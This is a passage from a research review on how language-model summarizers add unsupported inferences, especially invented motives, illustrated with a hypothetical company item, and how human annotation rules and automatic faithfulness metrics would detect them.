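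Long chains can also make a small tendency look large. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) ran chains of 50 retellings with six models. Suppose a model gave an ambiguous event a darker meaning in 2% of retellings and never changed it back. After 50 retellings, about 64% of chains would have the darker version, compared with 2% of single summaries. Chains can therefore help reveal a weak tendency, but they are a poor measure of how often it affects ordinary summaries. They better represent news that passes through several AI systems in turn.

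### Motives for a whistleblower

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked about motives directly. They used a story from an earlier psychology study about Stephan, an insurance company employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In different versions, he tells nobody, reports it inside the company, goes to the regulator, or goes to a newspaper. In the original study, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Google's Gemma 4 12B complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

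Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of the people's answers included a malicious motive, such as getting back at the colleagues or embarrassing them. For Gemma the figure was between 0% and 1%, even though it had to supply some motive to finish the sentence. Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and Gemma named a malicious motive in 55% to 93% of its completions. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, the figure was between 0% and 7%.

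Other models gave similar results with a related story, in which a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the physician reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, and five older models from other developers all rated the physician's intent to harm the colleague lower than people did.

Models might represent such suspicions internally but leave them out of their answers because developers trained them to be polite. Wu and Shi tested this in Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that here detect motives in a model's internal activity. The internal signal for malice was about as weak as Gemma's malice ratings, so there was no sign of a hidden suspicion. The signals for duty and concern for others were weaker than the ratings, which suggests that Gemma's ratings exaggerated the physician's virtue. Probes can miss information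 that a model stores in a more complicated form, and this test covered only one fairly small model.

This is the strongest evidence against a general tilt towards wrongdoing, but it concerns people most readers would admire. Gemma treated those who did nothing more harshly. Every completion about a silent Stephan gave self-interest as his motive, compared with 81% of people's answers. Gemma also rated the silent physician lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. Norvale is neither a whistleblower nor a silent witness to fraud, so it is hard to tell which treatment it would get.

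The grudge result may be more relevant to Norvale. A grudge gives Stephan a reason to act out of malice but doesn't show that he did, yet Gemma added the malice in most completions. Similarly, a loss gives a company a reason to want a less demanding auditor but doesn't show that the company acted on it. How a summarizer describes Norvale may depend on whether it treats the loss more like the grudge or the armchair.

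### Summaries written for one side

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, ran the only one of these experiments that used full summaries of real documents. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them in criminal cases. The models summarized each criminal judgment for a judge, for a prosecutor, for a defence lawyer and with no role specified. Other models listed the facts in the judgment, labelled each as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and checked whether each summary included it. The measure of slant is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included.

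By this measure the roles made little difference. The defence lawyer's summaries scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which model did the labelling, and the prosecutor's scored 0.001 or 0.019. Summaries with no role scored 0.047 or 0.048, so they leaned further towards the defence than the defence lawyer's did. These differences are small compared with the variation between evaluation set-ups.

Three annotators with Swiss legal training had a different impression when they read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The instructions probably explain much of this. Cho and colleagues told the model to give the defence lawyer supporting arguments and rebut likely counterarguments, but to consider evidence on both sides when writing for the prosecutor. Still, the annotators'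 judgments suggest that readers can find a summary slanted even when its selection of facts is fairly balanced, as they might with Norvale summary C.

The method couldn't have detected an invented motive, because it checks which facts from the judgment appear in the summary but doesn't check for claims that the summary adds. If a prosecutor's summary had added that the defendant acted out of greed, its score would have stayed the same.

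### A tilt towards explanation or towards wrongdoing

In most of these tasks, the models had to explain an unusual day, complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted or rate a suspected connection. They could not just report the facts, as a summary of the Norvale item should. A model might rate the link between Norvale's auditor and its loss at 6 out of 7 but still write summary A when asked for a summary. The subjects were also mostly fictional or anonymous. A real company's name could make a model more careful, if its developers have trained it to avoid accusing real people and organizations, or less careful, if it has learned from old news stories to associate the company with scandal.

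There is fairly good evidence that models tend to add explanations. They added causes to UFO sightings and to students' bad nights, where there was nobody to blame. The evidence that they have a general tendency to imply wrongdoing is mixed. The Knobe effect and the retelling chains support it, the high ratings for the coworker and the construction companies are consistent with either tendency, and the whistleblower study is evidence against it.

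Most of the results fit the hypothesis that models readily explain events but choose a discreditable explanation mainly when the input gives grounds for suspicion. The experiments have not established this, because they used different models, tasks and measures. If it is right, summaries should often include accusing motives when a document places two facts that look suspicious together side by side, and rarely otherwise. Changing Norvale's €4 million loss to a €4 million profit should then remove most of the accusations but leave some harmless invented motives, such as saving money.

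## Annotated summaries: how often inferences are added and who counts them as errors

In most of the controlled experiments, models had to explain something. To find out what models add when someone only wants a summary, researchers ask people to compare summaries with their sources and mark whatever the source doesn't support. Even for a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error rates range from 3% of sentences to 84% of summaries. Part of this range comes from the choice of documents and whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries, but much of it comes from the rule about which inferences a summary may include.

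### Labels for degrees of support

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually precise labeling rules. Its dataset, VeriGray, has 412 summaries of short passages, split into 2,044 sentences, each labeled separately. In the definitions below, S is the source document, x is the summary sentence, W is knowledge of the world, and ⊨ means "entails".

- Explicitly-Supported: S ⊨ x, and every event, relation and state in x has an equivalent in S.
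- Implicitly-Supported: S ⊨ x, but something in x has no direct equivalent in S.
- Contradicting: S ⊨ not-x.
- Out-Dependent: S alone does not entail x, but S and W together do.
- Fabricated: S entails neither x nor not-x, and adding W does not make x follow.
- Ambiguous: the sentence or the source has several interpretations, and they lead to different labels.

A seventh label, No-Fact, covers sentences such as "would you like to learn more?" A summary saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times is an example of Out-Dependent. The article said only that he had collected six green jackets, so a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives one.

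By these definitions, Norvale summary A is Explicitly-Supported. B is Implicitly-Supported because the item gives the two months but not the interval between them. C is Fabricated because the item doesn't support "quietly", and one unsupported word is enough to change the label of the whole sentence.

D is also Fabricated, as long as nothing outside the item shows that Norvale meant to hide the loss. If a court later found that Norvale did mean to hide it, D would become Out-Dependent, which Ding and colleagues count as "not sure" rather than unfaithful. The label would change even though the summary and its source had not, and even if the summarizer knew nothing about the court's finding.

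Before using the Out-Dependent label, annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article or a mainstream news site. This works well for facts about green jackets but is riskier for accusations, because an annotator might cite a news story that only repeats the suspicion.

### Hints and accusations in the source

Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as background that belongs to every document, not as outside knowledge. This includes lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic knowledge, and so the ability to work out implicatures. This is sensible in ordinary cases. If an article says that Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married, a summary saying that they fell in love first should pass.

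But the Norvale item reports a change of auditor alongside a loss and ends with unanswered questions, so a reader could reasonably think the reporter was suggesting a cover-up. If that suggestion is part of the document, an annotator could label D Implicitly-Supported, and D would count as faithful.

There are two good replies to this. First, the definitions require entailment, and the cover-up is at most an implicature, which the reporter could have cancelled. Second, Ding and colleagues instructed LLM judges to accept a sentence that is weaker or less certain than the document, but to consider the label Fabricated if any part is stronger or more certain. D is much more certain than the item. However, the formal definitions don't include this condition, so two careful annotators could still disagree about D.

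The guidelines also have a rule for quotations, which would matter if the item contained an accusation. Ding and colleagues treat quotations from a clearly identified source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents with confidence. A summary of anonymous claims has to convey uncertainty. In the version of the item where a former director makes the allegation, D would therefore count as supported if the item named the director. The researchers borrowed this convention from how people read academic papers, where a quotation is less likely to be an accusation from someone with a grievance.

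### How often models add things

Across all the models in VeriGray, 61% of sentences were Explicitly-Supported and 13% Implicitly-Supported. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated (12% of all sentences). Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. But another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. An evaluator who counted outside knowledge and doubtful readings as errors would therefore report an error rate of about 22% for GPT-5.

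The newest summarizer in VeriGray is GPT-5, from 2025, so these figures may not apply to current models. They also cover all kinds of unsupported additions, not just invented motives.

VeriGray's passages come from an earlier collection by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*. They took summaries by ten models and kept passages that had caused trouble for automatic detectors, meaning that popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The final collection has 66 passages and 660 summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every doubtful stretch of text with one of three labels:

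- Benign: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
- Questionable: not clearly a hallucination, so that the verdict may depend on whom one asks.
- Unwanted: clearly a hallucination and not benign.

The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one hallucination for five of the ten models, first counting only unwanted additions, then counting the milder types as well.

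| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5 | 59.0 | 65.6 |
| Command-R | 73.8 | 83.6 | 93.4 |

The choice of rule changes the models' ranking as well as their error rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Gemini 1.5 Flash when only unwanted additions counted as errors, but worse under the other two rules. In about a fifth of Claude's summaries, the most serious problem was a benign addition.

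Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries here but was unfaithful in only 3% of its sentences in VeriGray, which reuses some of the same summaries. Part of the difference comes from counting summaries in one case and sentences in the other. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of being unfaithful, about 14% of summaries (1 − 0.97⁵) would contain at least one unfaithful sentence. Independence is a fair approximation, because Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence was a poor predictor of an error in the next. The rest of the gap, from 14% to 49%, must come from other differences. Ding and colleagues dropped some passages, including very short and self-contradictory ones, and relabelled everything under their own definitions.

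### Whether a plausible accusation could be benign

An annotator might well call D benign, since companies sometimes change auditors to hide losses and D makes sense of the item's facts. A business reader might prefer D to A because it explains why the change matters.

This would be an easy mistake to make. Common sense supports the claim that some companies hide losses, but not that Norvale did. The definition also depends on what a reader finds acceptable, and readers can accept an explanation that is unfair to someone else, in this case Norvale, which is the most likely to object to D.

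D fits the unwanted label better. Bao and colleagues apply it to additions that contradict the passage or are "neither supported by the passage, nor inferrable from it, nor factual". But annotators can rarely check a private motive, so many would probably choose "questionable" instead. D could also count as a circumstantial inference, a category from research on dialogue summaries.

Whether annotators call an addition benign affects how detectors score in tests. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it had an unwanted or questionable addition, but not if it had only benign ones. If annotators called D benign, a detector that flagged it would be marked wrong.

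Even specialists had trouble applying the labels. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable cases, with benign additions counted as consistent. These scores include a second round in which annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

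Ding and colleagues re-examined some of the disputed cases. In one, a summary said that the golfer Camilo Villegas had tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable. The record was for the players' combined total of five holes-in-one that day, so Ding and colleagues labelled the sentence Fabricated. The annotators could have settled their disagreement by rereading the article.

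### Two written rules

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, the guideline that accepts reasonable implications was written for a model. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B generates an argument that a summary sentence is faithful, a second generates the opposing argument, and a third applies the guideline to produce a tentative verdict. Crowd workers read the arguments and the verdict before choosing a label, so the guideline reaches them mainly through a model's interpretation of it.

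In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) gave LLM judges a stricter rule. A sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Judges should call a sentence unfaithful if it contains "unsupported inferences" or if they are in doubt.

Both rules should reject D, but an annotator who suspects wrongdoing and finds D reasonable could pass it under the 2025 guideline by interpreting "explicitly supported" generously. The 2026 prompt requires annotators to reject D if they have any doubt about it.

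The 2026 prompt may be more lenient toward C than the 2025 benchmark. It allows stylistic paraphrasing and limits the judgment to factual content, so a judge could excuse "quietly" as a matter of style. The 2025 benchmark lists unsupported "subjective opinions, or biases" among its errors, which gives an annotator a clear reason to reject C. B passes under both rules because it follows from the dates and neither rule covers insinuation.

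Other recent error lists differ in where they would put D. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) sorts hallucinations that detectors missed. It counts an invented purpose or causal explanation as a genuine error, but treats an annotator's mark on a "modest inference" as a possible labelling mistake. It has a separate category for evaluative wording, where "quietly" would fit. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a judging prompt that lists ten error types for summaries of financial texts. D would fit two of them, causal fabrication (an invented link between cause and effect) and unsupported inference (a conclusion that goes beyond the text). Someone who counted only one type could miss half or more of the invented motives, depending on how the judge classified them.

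Zhang and colleagues also tested their strict rule on sentences from the 2025 benchmark. They split each sentence into small claims and had five models check every claim against the source. In 9.8% of the sentences that people had passed, all five models rejected at least one claim. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed five errors. One sentence called a disease "rare" when the source did not. Another said a resolution had passed unanimously, though the record contained only the phrase "the ayes have it".

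The researchers found a similar pattern in TofuEval, a collection of dialogue summaries. The models flagged 13.9% of the sentences that annotators had passed, and the researchers confirmed errors in four of a sample of ten. In one case, a speaker only asked what would happen to a catalog, but the summary said there might be a battle over its ownership. Annotators had accepted this sentence even though it invents a possible dispute. A sample of ten is too small for a reliable error rate, but it shows that human annotators can miss plausible additions like this one.

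### One bad sentence among good ones

Many older collections give each summary a single label. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a strict label equals the lowest of the sentence labels (1 for faithful, 0 for unfaithful). Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators often go by the average instead and pass a summary if most of it is right. They call this averaging bias. This bias would matter for Norvale if D appeared in a five-sentence summary whose other four sentences were accurate.

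To test for the bias, they had five models label every sentence in four collections, then compared the lowest and the average sentence label with the label for the whole summary. If the models made no mistakes and the annotators were strict, the lowest label would match the annotators' label exactly, a correlation of 1. The correlation with the average would be

√( M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)) )

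where M is the number of sentences in a summary and p is the share of sentences that are faithful. With five sentences and p at 90%, this is about 0.90. An average that does as well as the lowest label, or better, is therefore a sign of averaging. The test works only if the models are fairly accurate, because one false alarm changes the lowest label from 1 to 0 but changes the average much less.

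The average correlated better than the lowest label for all five models in two collections, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five in the other two. On HaluEval, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest label.

Two problems weaken this evidence. HaluEval assumed that its human-written summaries were faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions, so its labels don't show how annotators judge a summary. For AggreFact-Other, a model passes the test only if it mislabels fewer than 32.2% of sentences. All five estimated error rates were below this limit, but for three models the margin of error extended above it.

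The researchers' manual review is more convincing. They looked at summaries that had passed although all five models rejected at least one sentence. They checked 51 rejected sentences from the three collections other than HaluEval and confirmed that 37 were unfaithful. Some of these were only web clutter, such as an invitation to click for Manchester United news, but others were substantive errors. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said their manager was six games from winning the title.

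Labelling each sentence separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Only the purpose in D is invented, so an annotator who judges a sentence by its overall accuracy could still mark D as accurate.

### Who does the labelling

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the number of errors found depends on the annotators. Three groups judged whether 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit were consistent with the stories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries consistent, compared with 64% for freelancers hired through Upwork and 45% for the researchers themselves.

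They then merged the errors found by three methods: freelancers checking each sentence, researchers debating each summary until they agreed, and freelancers checking a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. Only 37.5% of the summaries had no errors in the merged set. The freelancers who checked each sentence agreed with one another almost perfectly, at 0.85, but caught only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries, so high agreement can mean that everyone missed the same errors.

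GPT-4's suggestions helped people notice more errors but also led them to accept some that weren't real. In one case, they accepted GPT-4's argument that a character was not the victim of a curse, although she says in the story that the curse had condemned her to her way of life. The 2025 benchmark has its model generate arguments for both sides, partly to avoid this effect. Experts who rechecked samples of the benchmark's labels found a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for an older benchmark that gave annotators one model's opinion. In the older benchmark, 95% of the wrong labels agreed with the model.

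Subbiah and colleagues also told annotators to ignore commentary, meaning sentences that interpret a story's themes instead of describing its plot. This is reasonable for fiction, but in a news summary the same instruction could lead annotators to skip a sentence such as "The change raises questions about Norvale's honesty", which would harm the company more than a wrong date.

### Motives and causes in fiction

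Studies of fiction come closest to counting invented motives, because some classify errors about causes and characters' inner lives. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recently published novels to check 3,158 claims from 130 summaries by five models. Of the 205 unfaithful claims they sorted by type, about 11% concerned causes and effects, and 7.5% what a character thought or felt.

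That is roughly 38 claims (1.2% of the total), or about one for every three or four summaries. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers left out unclear cases and claims that the book partly supported. But not every error about a cause or a feeling is an invented motive, and newer models may make fewer of them.

Some of the errors make a character look worse, and others make a character look better. One summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace server, though the reader who checked it thought he was only being protective of someone else. Another said that a character felt admiration, which the reader found nowhere in the book. Three models in the Reddit collection gave a warm account of a narrator's visit to their mother's grave, although the mother had been cruel. The studies didn't count how many errors there were of each kind, so they can't show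 whether summarizers tend to invent discreditable motives.

In *Reading Subtext* (2024), by Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, nine writers checked summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories. They could mark errors about a character's feelings separately from errors about causes. More than half of each model's summaries (GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B) misrepresented something in the story. A writer knows what their characters wanted, so this is one of the few settings where an annotator can tell a wrong motive from one the text just doesn't state.

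### How detectors compare with the annotators

Bao and colleagues tested twelve automatic detectors against their annotators' labels. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers had chosen passages on which detectors disagreed, so the detectors should do better on ordinary summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 71.9% on this collection for a later method, FaithJudge, with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge.

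On VeriGray, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. It caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences, and about 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, but 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Four models trained specifically to detect hallucinations scored between 53% and 66%.

These scores leave out the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, which people find hardest to classify. When Ding and colleagues tested the LLM judges on all the labels, the judges missed most of the sentences in both groups and usually mistook Out-Dependent sentences for faithful ones. GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators prompted a second look at the labels.

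Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had collected raised its balanced accuracy only slightly, to 83.6%. But this version labelled more than 60% of sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A publisher could accept these sentences and have a person check the rest. If the detector classified the Norvale summaries correctly, it would accept A and send B, C and D to an editor, who could then consider what B suggests even though B is faithful.

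## Tests of automatic metrics: which ones catch an invented motive

VeriGray and FaithBench test detectors on errors of every kind, so the detectors' scores don't show whether they would catch an invented motive. An automatic metric compares a summary with its source and returns a score, and a developer chooses a threshold below which a summary counts as unfaithful. Some metrics compare words, while others compare sentences, answers to questions, grammatical links or separate claims. This choice affects whether they can detect the purpose clause in D, "to conceal a €4 million loss". All the Norvale scores below are inferred from how each method works. Nobody has measured them, and a real model could behave differently.

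### Word overlap

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE, the best known, compares a summary with a human-written reference, but the same count also works against the source:

| Summary sentence | Words that appear in the Norvale item |
|---|---|
| A | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| D | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| A with "April" instead of "March" | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| "Norvale changed its auditor in March to save money" | 7 of 9 (78%) |
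| "The company switched auditors in March and announced a €4 million loss in May" | 8 of 14 (57%) |

D scores almost as high as A because "conceal" is its only word that doesn't appear in the item ("to" appears in "reply to questions"). D also scores higher than the summaries with the wrong month and the harmless motive, and higher than the faithful paraphrase. Its accusation uses almost only words from the item, while the harmless motive needs new ones.

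Later similarity metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words, so "switched" counts as close to "changed". *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes these metrics as more robust to changes of wording. That would raise the paraphrase's score, but D would still closely resemble the item.

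### Entailment between sentences

Entailment metrics use a classifier that estimates the probability that one text entails another. Developers train such classifiers mostly on pairs of single sentences, and they cope badly with whole documents. In an example from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary had no support, yet a classifier that read the full document and summary together put the probability of entailment at 0.91. The researchers' solution has four steps:

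1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Estimate the probability of entailment for every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the score from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these scores over the summary.

In the example, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the method correctly identified the third as unsupported. A second version replaces the third step with a small trained layer that uses the scores from all the source sentences. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries by models from 2021 or earlier.

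No sentence in the Norvale item entails D, so D will probably get a low score, which is correct. But A probably will too, because neither sentence entails it by itself. The first doesn't mention a loss, and the second doesn't mention an auditor. A more accurate classifier would make this worse, because "not entailed" is the correct answer when A is paired with either sentence. Splitting A into two sentences, one for each event, would raise its score to nearly 1 without changing its content.

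Such fusions are common. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) estimated that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the collection, combine material from more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window.

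Their own method, InFusE, starts with the source sentence that best supports a summary sentence and adds the next best until the probability of "neutral" stops falling. In principle, this lets it distinguish A from D. For A, it should add the second event to the first and find that the two together entail the summary. For D, no further sentence supplies the purpose, so the verdict should stay neutral.

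In practice, InFusE was only slightly better than the simpler version of SummaC. Averaged over seven summarization tasks, it scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for SummaC and 50% for guessing. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC). InFusE did comparatively well on sentences that linked statements wrongly. But it gave some faulty sentences scores close to 1, mostly sentences that shared nearly all their words with the source, as D does.

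### Averaging over a summary

Suppose D is one sentence in a ten-sentence summary. The other nine are faithful and score 0.95 each, and the classifier correctly gives D only 0.05. The summary's average score is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86. A summary of ten faithful sentences that score 0.85 each, perhaps because they paraphrase freely, would rank below the one with the accusation.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, produced this effect deliberately. They took summaries with known errors and appended random sentences from the source, which were faithful but did not correct the errors. Four of the six metrics they tested gave the longer summaries disproportionately high scores, and the gain was often at least as large as the gain from correcting the error. Adding empty stock phrases also inflated several metrics' scores.

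Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would give the ten-sentence summary 0.05, but a single false alarm, such as the low score SummaC would probably give A, would then give a sound summary a low score too. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the score for each sentence, so that an editor can check the lowest-scoring ones.

### Questions and answers

Question-answering metrics test whether questions get the same answers from the source as from the summary. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) selects noun phrases from the summary, and a model writes a question that each phrase answers. A second model discards any question it can't answer from the summary, then answers the rest from the source. The score is the average match between the two sets of answers, and a question that can't be answered from the source scores zero. If a summary says the Knicks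 beat the Bucks but the source says they beat the Rockets, the two answers to "Who did the Knicks beat?" will differ.

For D, the noun phrases would be "Norvale", "its auditor", "March" and "a €4 million loss". A model can correctly answer the questions about the first three from the item. The fourth question would be something like "What did Norvale change its auditor to conceal?", and the item doesn't contain the answer, so D should score 3/4. However, the question presupposes that Norvale was concealing something, and the loss is the only thing in the item that a company might want to conceal. If the model answers "a €4 million loss", D scores 4/4, the same as A.

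The method never generates the obvious question, "Why did Norvale change its auditor?", because it selects only noun phrases as answers, and the answer here is a purpose clause. The harmless motive "to save money" would probably score worse than D, since the model would find no mention of savings in the item.

### Grammatical links

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, check smaller units. A parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, and a classifier then estimates, for each link separately, whether the source supports the relation it expresses. Leaving out minor words, D has seven links:

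- Norvale – changed (who changed something)
- auditor – changed (what it changed)
- its – auditor (whose auditor)
- March – changed (when)
- conceal – changed (for what purpose)
- loss – conceal (what it concealed)
- €4 million – loss (how large a loss)

The item supports all of these links except the two that involve "conceal", so an ideal classifier would give D an average of 5/7, or 0.71, and would show an editor which word was the problem. All of A's links should pass if the classifier reads both of the source sentences they come from.

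Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if even one of its links is unsupported, which would rule out D. But in their experiments they averaged the links' scores, because using the lowest score was very unstable. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) uses the same kind of classifier and applies the original definition.

The classifier's training may also limit how well it recognizes invented purposes. Goyal and Durrett labelled links automatically, taking supported ones from good paraphrases and unsupported ones from a paraphrasing model's least likely outputs. In a sample of 100 sentence pairs, these labels matched the researchers' own 82% of the time. But paraphrasing models may seldom invent purposes, which would leave the classifier few examples to learn from.

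### Results by type of error

The best-known comparison of metrics by error type, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), used 2,250 summaries by nine systems from before the era of large language models. Three crowd workers checked each summary, marking unfaithful sentences and classifying each error. The researchers calculated how well each metric's scores correlated with the workers' judgments, controlling for the system and the collection of articles.

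All the correlations were weak (1 would be perfect agreement). BERTScore had a correlation of 0.27, and FactCC, an entailment metric trained on artificial errors, had 0.20. Goyal and Durrett's metric had 0.16, and ROUGE had between 0.12 and 0.14. Two question-answering metrics older than QAFactEval had 0.06 and 0.00.

To find out which errors a metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. If the correlation fell, the metric had been detecting that group. The group most relevant to D is discourse errors, which include wrong causal links and wrong time order. Goyal and Durrett's metric detected these best. FactCC hardly detected them, and both question-answering metrics correlated negatively with them, perhaps because the metrics' training questions were mostly about people and things.

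This ordering fits the reasoning about D but supports it less than it seems to. The discourse group also includes pronouns that refer to the wrong person or thing, which were among the most common errors in the longer summaries, so the result may mainly reflect pronoun errors. The workers also might not have put D in this group. They had a separate category for material from outside the article, which ROUGE detected best, and their chance-corrected agreement on categories was only 0.39. The researchers recorded no discourse errors in the one-sentence summaries, and D is one sentence long.

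### Trained checkers

Trained checkers are small models built to judge whether a text supports a claim. One of them, AlignScore, learned from 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore divides the source into passages of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every passage, keeps each sentence's best score and averages those scores. The whole Norvale item fits in one passage, so A's score shouldn't drop because it combines two sentences. D's score depends on what the model has learned about purposes, and in a long summary the average could hide a low score.

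AlignScore can react sharply to trivial changes and miss real errors. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a supported claim, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. When they misspelled Marie Louise, Napoleon's wife, as "Mari Louze", it stayed at 0.97. They trained an improved version on about a tenth of the data, adding examples with altered names and numbers. On ten collections of summaries into which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors, the average AUC was 84.6% for their version, 80.6% for AlignScore, 69.4% for QAFactEval and 59.6% for SummaC. Trained checkers clearly outperformed the older families on these errors. However, the added examples teach a model to catch errors such as a wrong month and don't teach it to catch an invented motive.

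*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker whose training is closer to what D requires. To make a training example, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into simple facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then writes a document containing all these sentences. The document supports the claim, but usually no longer does if one sentence is removed. The checker learns both to combine evidence, as A requires, and to reject a claim if part of it lacks support. It also judges each summary sentence separately instead of averaging. On a benchmark of ten collections, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

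One step in this process could make the checker worse at detecting invented motives. If the original claim contains a purpose and GPT-3.5 leaves it out when listing the facts, GPT-4 would write a document that doesn't mention the purpose, but the training example would still label the full claim as supported. The checker would learn from such examples to accept purposes without evidence. Whether this happened often enough to matter depends on how GPT-3.5 split the claims and on the developers' quality checks.

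A newer test suggests that checkers do worse on errors that language models make unprompted. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, wanted to catch errors while a model is still writing, so they tested MiniCheck on summaries cut off at various points. They measured F1, which combines the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. MiniCheck scored 72.9% on summaries that a model had edited to insert an error, but 33.3% on summaries with naturally occurring errors. A checker they trained on unfinished text scored 78.1% on the first kind and 47.6% on the second.

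Part of this gap may come from how often errors occurred, since false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Unfinished sentences are also harder to judge than complete ones. Still, inserted errors are often swapped names or negations, whereas an invented motive is more like the errors models make naturally.

### Splitting sentences into claims

Another approach splits each summary sentence into separate claims, checks each one against the source and reports the share that have support. A reasonable split of D is:

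- Norvale changed its auditor. (supported)
- The change took place in March. (supported)
- The purpose of the change was to conceal a €4 million loss. (unsupported)

D scores 2/3. "Norvale changed its auditor in April and reported a €4 million loss" also scores 2/3, because one of its three claims, the month, is wrong. An accusation of concealment therefore lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong date.

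A splitter can also drop the accusation. If the third claim becomes "Norvale had a €4 million loss", all three claims have support and D scores 3/3. Failing any sentence with an unsupported claim would fix the first problem but not this one, because no unsupported claim remains.

Whether a splitter keeps the purpose depends on what its developers count as a claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) splits sentences into properties of individuals and relations between them, and counts events as individuals, so "The change was for the purpose of concealment" is a relation between two events and gets its own line. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as one that would lose meaning if divided further, which should also preserve the purpose. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the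 most direct safeguard, a prompt that tells the model to list the relationships in a sentence before splitting it and gives purpose as an example.

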